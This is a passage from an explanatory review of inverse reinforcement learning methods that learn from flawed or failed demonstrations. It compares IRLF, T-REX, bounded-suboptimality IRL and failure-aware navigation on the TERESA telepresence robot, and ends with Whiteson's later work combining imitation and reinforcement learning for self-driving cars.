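For the second level, Shiarlis and colleagues used deep learning, which fits a neural network with many layers to the data, in September 2017. Their method learns a control policy from demonstrations of correct behaviour, and they applied it to two social tasks for a semi-autonomous telepresence robot. They removed the elements of the method one at a time and found that it needed all of them. The method outperformed gradient boosting regression, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the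 errors of those before it. This shows that the network made better use of the demonstrations, but the comparison with the hard-coded controller matters more to a robot builder, and the team made a more modest claim about that comparison.

By February 2017 the complete robot could drive, approach people and position itself during a conversation on its own, as the project had intended. In the Robohub article, Whiteson wrote that the project had "repeatedly validated" the robot with dozens of elderly people at the French day centre, and that the results showed semi-autonomous telepresence could play a key role in improving remote interaction.

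The article does not report what the trials measured or how large any improvement was. Trials with dozens of the intended users are a more realistic test than one with two people in a laboratory, and they suggest the whole system worked well enough to use. But the robot combined learned behaviour with ordinary programming, such as the code that matched its head height to the users', so even a clear improvement in their conversations would not show how much of it came from learning the costs.

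## Choosing a method when demonstrations are flawed

IRLF can learn from bad drives, but *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* points out that someone must label every demonstration as a success or a failure, and that the reward must be a linear combination of features known in advance. The algorithm also needs a model of how actions change the state to work out a policy's feature expectations.

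### What goes wrong when the conditions fail

If drives are mislabelled, the robot learns to copy the wrong ones. In the armchair example, the robot spent 20% of its time inside the woman's personal space on successful drives and 80% on failed ones. If two of ten drives labelled as successes were really failures, the average for the ten would rise to 32%. IRLF would match that average, so the robot would spend more time in her personal space than it did on the real successes, however long it trained. Labelling drives only as successes or failures also discards information. The TERESA team collected ratings from 1 to 5, but to use them in IRLF it would have to choose a cut-off and treat a 3 the same as either a 1 or a 5.

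If a feature such as hearing loss is missing, the robot keeps the same distance from everyone. A linear reward can fail even when the builder has measured the right feature. Suppose again that the right distance for a conversation is 1.5 metres, and that distance is the only feature. A positive weight rewards the robot for backing away as far as it can, and a negative weight rewards it for coming as close as it can, so no weight makes it prefer 1.5 metres. The robot might still average 1.5 metres by standing too close in some conversations and too far away in others.

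A wrong model is harder to notice because the algorithm's own figures look fine. If the wheels slip on a polished floor, the robot may stop 20 centimetres past where the model predicts. The predicted drives then match the operator's, but the real robot keeps stopping too close.

*Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Li and Zhang, 2019) uses neither the model nor the hand-picked features. A neural network learns the features while a simulated robot practises grasping, and a physics engine automatically labels each human attempt as a success or failure. When trained on two successes for every failure, the method had an error below 1% on a box-shaped object, compared with 4% for maximum entropy IRL trained on successes alone. The paper does not compare the method with IRLF.

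*TW-CRL* also uses practice in place of a model. It gives the largest scores to the last moments of an attempt, positive after a success and negative after a failure. It matched or beat six other methods on eight simulated tasks, but IRLF was not among the six. Practice is easy in a simulator, but a robot in a day centre should not learn by colliding with people.

### Rankings instead of labels

T-REX, the method that *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations* introduced in 2019, replaces the two labels with a ranking. Someone puts the demonstrations in order from worst to best, by whatever means they like, including ratings on a scale. A neural network then learns a reward that gives better demonstrations higher totals. If drive j ranks above drive i, the network's predicted probability of that order is:

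P(j better than i) = exp(R(j)) / (exp(R(i)) + exp(R(j)))

R is the total of the learned reward along a drive. Training raises this probability for all the ranked pairs.

Suppose three drives intrude on the woman's space for 6, 4 and 2 seconds, and the operator ranks them from worst to best in that order. A reward of −0.5 per second gives the first two drives totals of −3 and −2, so the predicted probability that the second is better is 73%. A reward of −1 per second raises it to 88%, so training favours the larger penalty. A robot that maximises this reward will try to avoid intruding at all, which is better than any of the drives it learned from. Maximum causal entropy IRL would instead match their average of 4 seconds. The ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, which would give either order of any two drives a probability of 50%.

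The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari video games. For each game, they ranked 12 recordings of a program that was still learning to play by their true scores. They trained the network to compare short clips from these recordings, which provided thousands of training examples. T-REX then used reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error, to maximise the learned reward. It beat the best recording in seven of the eight games. In Breakout it scored 221, compared with 32 for the best recording, and in Q\*bert it scored about 32,000, compared with 800.

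T-REX did not need perfect rankings. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairs. When online workers ranked the Atari recordings, they got between 63% and 88% of the pairs right, and T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five games. Ranking recordings by when the learner made them also worked fairly well on simulated robots. A robot builder could rank a trainee operator's drives the same way, assuming the later ones are better.

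In the eighth game, Hero, T-REX scored zero, although the recordings averaged 6,742 points. IRLF is partly protected against this kind of failure because it must match the successful demonstrations. T-REX doesn't have to match them, so a reward that ranks the recorded drives correctly can still favour absurd behaviour that none of them show. In the armchair example, the robot could most easily avoid intruding by never setting off, and a ranking of three completed drives provides no evidence against that. T-REX is therefore a better choice when the builder can test the resulting behaviour in simulation before anyone meets the robot.

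### Several imperfect operators

A ranking is of little use when two operators are equally good overall but at different things. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, ask for a different kind of information. For each operator, the builder declares an upper limit, ε, on how far that person falls short of the best possible behaviour. The method keeps only the rewards that satisfy

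best possible total − operator's total ≤ ε

for every operator at once. Each new operator can rule out more rewards and never brings any back.

The armchair example shows that demonstrations from two bad operators can be enough to identify the best drive. If a metre of progress earns 1 point and a second of intrusion loses c points, the three drives score 4 − c (the arc), 5 − 4c (the straight line) and 0 (staying put), as before. One operator always drives straight, which the builder judges to be at most 1 point short of the best. The other is too nervous to set off, which the builder judges to be at most 3.5 points short. The first limit requires c to be at most 0.67, and the second requires it to be at least 0.5. The arc is the best drive for every value in that range, although neither operator took it.

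If the operators record equal numbers of drives, the averages are 2.5 metres of progress and 2 seconds of intrusion. Maximum causal entropy IRL would instead learn to drive straight half the time and stay put the other half, because that is the only way to match those averages. IRLF would not help either, since neither operator supplied a successful demonstration.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated grid of 400 squares with 20 portals that move an agent between squares. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. The team measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short of the highest total possible under the learned reward, so zero is perfect. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall dropped from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method tends to reward whatever demonstrators do often,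 even if most of them are wrong.

The pattern was similar for a small language model trained on arithmetic problems, using demonstrators who could each operate one of five tools. The learned reward was higher for a correct answer than for a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

ε is hard to know. If the builder allowed the nervous operator only 3 points, c would have to be at least 1, and no reward would satisfy both limits. With generous limits of 3 and 5 points, c could be anything from 0 to 1.33, which includes values that make the straight line best. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results. That is reasonable, but the builder then needs another way to recognise good behaviour. The method also has not been tested on a real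 robot, so for now it is most attractive where operators have known, complementary weaknesses.

### Using failures to judge actions

In *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) observe that a crash is good evidence of where danger lies but a poor example of what to do. Their method trains a critic and a policy from recorded drives, with no further practice. The critic learns from both successes and failures to estimate the total reward likely to follow each action. The policy learns only from successes, and copies an action more often if the critic's estimate for it is high.

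For example, some successful drives may have squeezed through a narrow gap while others went round. If crashes in the gap lower the critic's estimate for squeezing through by 1, the successful drives through the gap get about 37% (exp(−1)) of their previous weight relative to the others. The policy never copies a crash, but it also cannot choose a detour unlike anything in the successful drives, so the builder still needs successful drives with good coverage.

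The team collected its data by running an existing navigation program in a simulated room, and nine-tenths of it came from successful drives. They tested four ways of training in three simulated rooms, with 50 tasks in each room and three trials.

| Training | Collisions, all rooms | Collisions, hardest room |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning on successes | 13.1% | 30.7% |
| Critic and policy both trained on successes | 12.3% | 27.4% |
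| Critic and policy both trained on a mixture | 14.8% | 32.4% |
| Critic trained on both, policy on successes | 10.9% | 25.3% |

Mixing the failures in with the successes gave the worst results, which supports treating them separately, as IRLF also does. The improvement from separating them was modest: across all rooms, the new method's collision rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than that of the version that used only successes, and the standard deviations of the two rates were 1.6 and 2.7 points. The new method also completed real routes on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one where the other methods crashed or got stuck, but Wang and colleagues give no collision rates for these runs.

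Their method also uses a handwritten reward, whereas IRLF was meant to learn the reward. The robot gets a bonus for arriving, a penalty for a collision, and a small bonus for each step towards the goal. This suits obstacles, because a robot can detect a collision, but it has no comparable sensor for detecting that it has interrupted a conversation. TERESA's button presses might provide that signal, if visitors pressed the button reliably.

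Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, train an agent without successful demonstrations. They reward it for behaving unlike recorded failures, and it also receives an occasional reward from the task itself. In five of six simulated tasks, one version of their method beat two methods that used expert demonstrations. Wu and Cao acknowledge that people may disagree about what counts as a failure.

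### A different meaning of failure

A builder searching for newer versions of IRLF will also find failure-aware IRL, which Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) developed for language models in *Learning from Failures*. A reward model learns from pairs of texts to give the preferable text in each pair a higher score. A "failure" is a pair that the model scores in the wrong order or almost equally, not a failed attempt at a task. Two excellent drives past an armchair would be a "failure" if the operator preferred one but the reward model scored them almost equally.

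The method looks for such pairs during training and fits an additional reward to them, with a stricter requirement on the gap between their scores. Patel and colleagues used it to reconstruct the reward they had used to train language models to avoid toxic text. For each model, they used 20,000 pairs, each with one text from before that training and one from after it. When they retrained a model with the reconstructed reward, about 6% of its outputs were toxic, compared with 9% with a reward from ordinary IRL and 4% with the original reward.

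It is less clear whether the reconstructed reward is closer to the original. The version that finds failures from the score gaps alone had a distance from the true reward of 0.82 or 0.85, depending on the underlying IRL method, compared with about 0.7 for ordinary IRL (lower is better). These figures contradict Patel and colleagues' claim that this version recovers the reward most faithfully. Only the version that used true toxicity labels to find failures came closer than ordinary IRL. The score-gap version probably did worse because some near-ties are real ties. Requiring a wide gap between two equally good texts narrows the range of possible rewards, but it may exclude the right one.

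This method cannot replace IRLF for someone with recordings of bad drives. It could help someone who already has pairs of drives, with a preferred drive in each pair, and wants to know which pairs are hard to rank using the learned reward.

### Whiteson's later work on driving

Whiteson went on to study imitation for self-driving cars. According to Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 136* (2025), he is a professor at Oxford and a senior staff research scientist at Waymo UK, and Waymo, a self-driving car company, bought his spin-out Latent Logic in 2019. He and eleven co-authors wrote *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022), the work that bears most directly on flawed demonstrations.

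The flaw in this case is mostly one of coverage. Human drivers are usually competent, but they seldom get into dangerous situations, so a car that imitates them has few examples of what to do in one. Deliberately recording failures, as IRLF allows, is not an attractive solution on public roads. Lu and colleagues instead combined imitation with reinforcement learning in simulation. Leaving out discounting and a term for randomness, the policy has to:

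maximise E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ E_D[ log π(a | s) ]

The first term is the expected total reward. The second is larger when the policy gives a high probability to the actions in the human data, D. λ sets the importance of imitation. Both terms guide the car in familiar situations, but it has to rely mainly on the reward in situations the data do not cover.

That simple reward penalises the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road's edge, and the penalty grows as the car gets closer. It doesn't cover smoothness, manners or most traffic rules, so the car has to learn those from human drivers. In TERESA's navigation, the team wanted to learn the costs from demonstrations, whereas here the researchers wrote down the part that is easy to specify.

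They used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes, and trained another model to predict which scenes were likely to lead to a collision or near miss. The results below are for training on the hardest tenth of the scenes. A failure means a collision or leaving the road, and progress is the distance covered along the route relative to the human driver's distance. The second imitation method, MGAIL, is trained in simulation to match the situations human drivers reach as well as their actions.

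| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

In the hardest scenes, the combination had 38% fewer failures than MGAIL, the better of the two imitation methods. Across all scenes, MGAIL did slightly better and its car got further. The combined method's car was evidently more hesitant, which is predictable because the method penalised closeness and didn't reward progress. Adding a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe.

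The simulation probably makes the combined method look worse than it is, because the other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react. A car that slowed down unexpectedly might be hit by one that would have braked in reality. The team examined 40 failures from each method and attributed 15 of the combined method's to this problem, compared with 6 of MGAIL's.

Other driving researchers now combine imitation and reinforcement learning. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, report that recent methods imitate first and then fine-tune with reinforcement learning, and they propose running the two in parallel. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also lists reinforcement learning as part of the company's training.

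*IGDrivSim* (2024), Whiteson's later work with Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, concerns how imitation can fail because a human driver and a car's sensors perceive different things. Better driving would not remove this flaw. If a driver brakes for a cyclist whom the sensors miss, the recording shows a car braking for no visible reason. Labelling the drive a success or a failure does not help, because the cyclist is still missing from the recorded state. The builder has to add a sensor or restrict the operator to what the robot can perceive.
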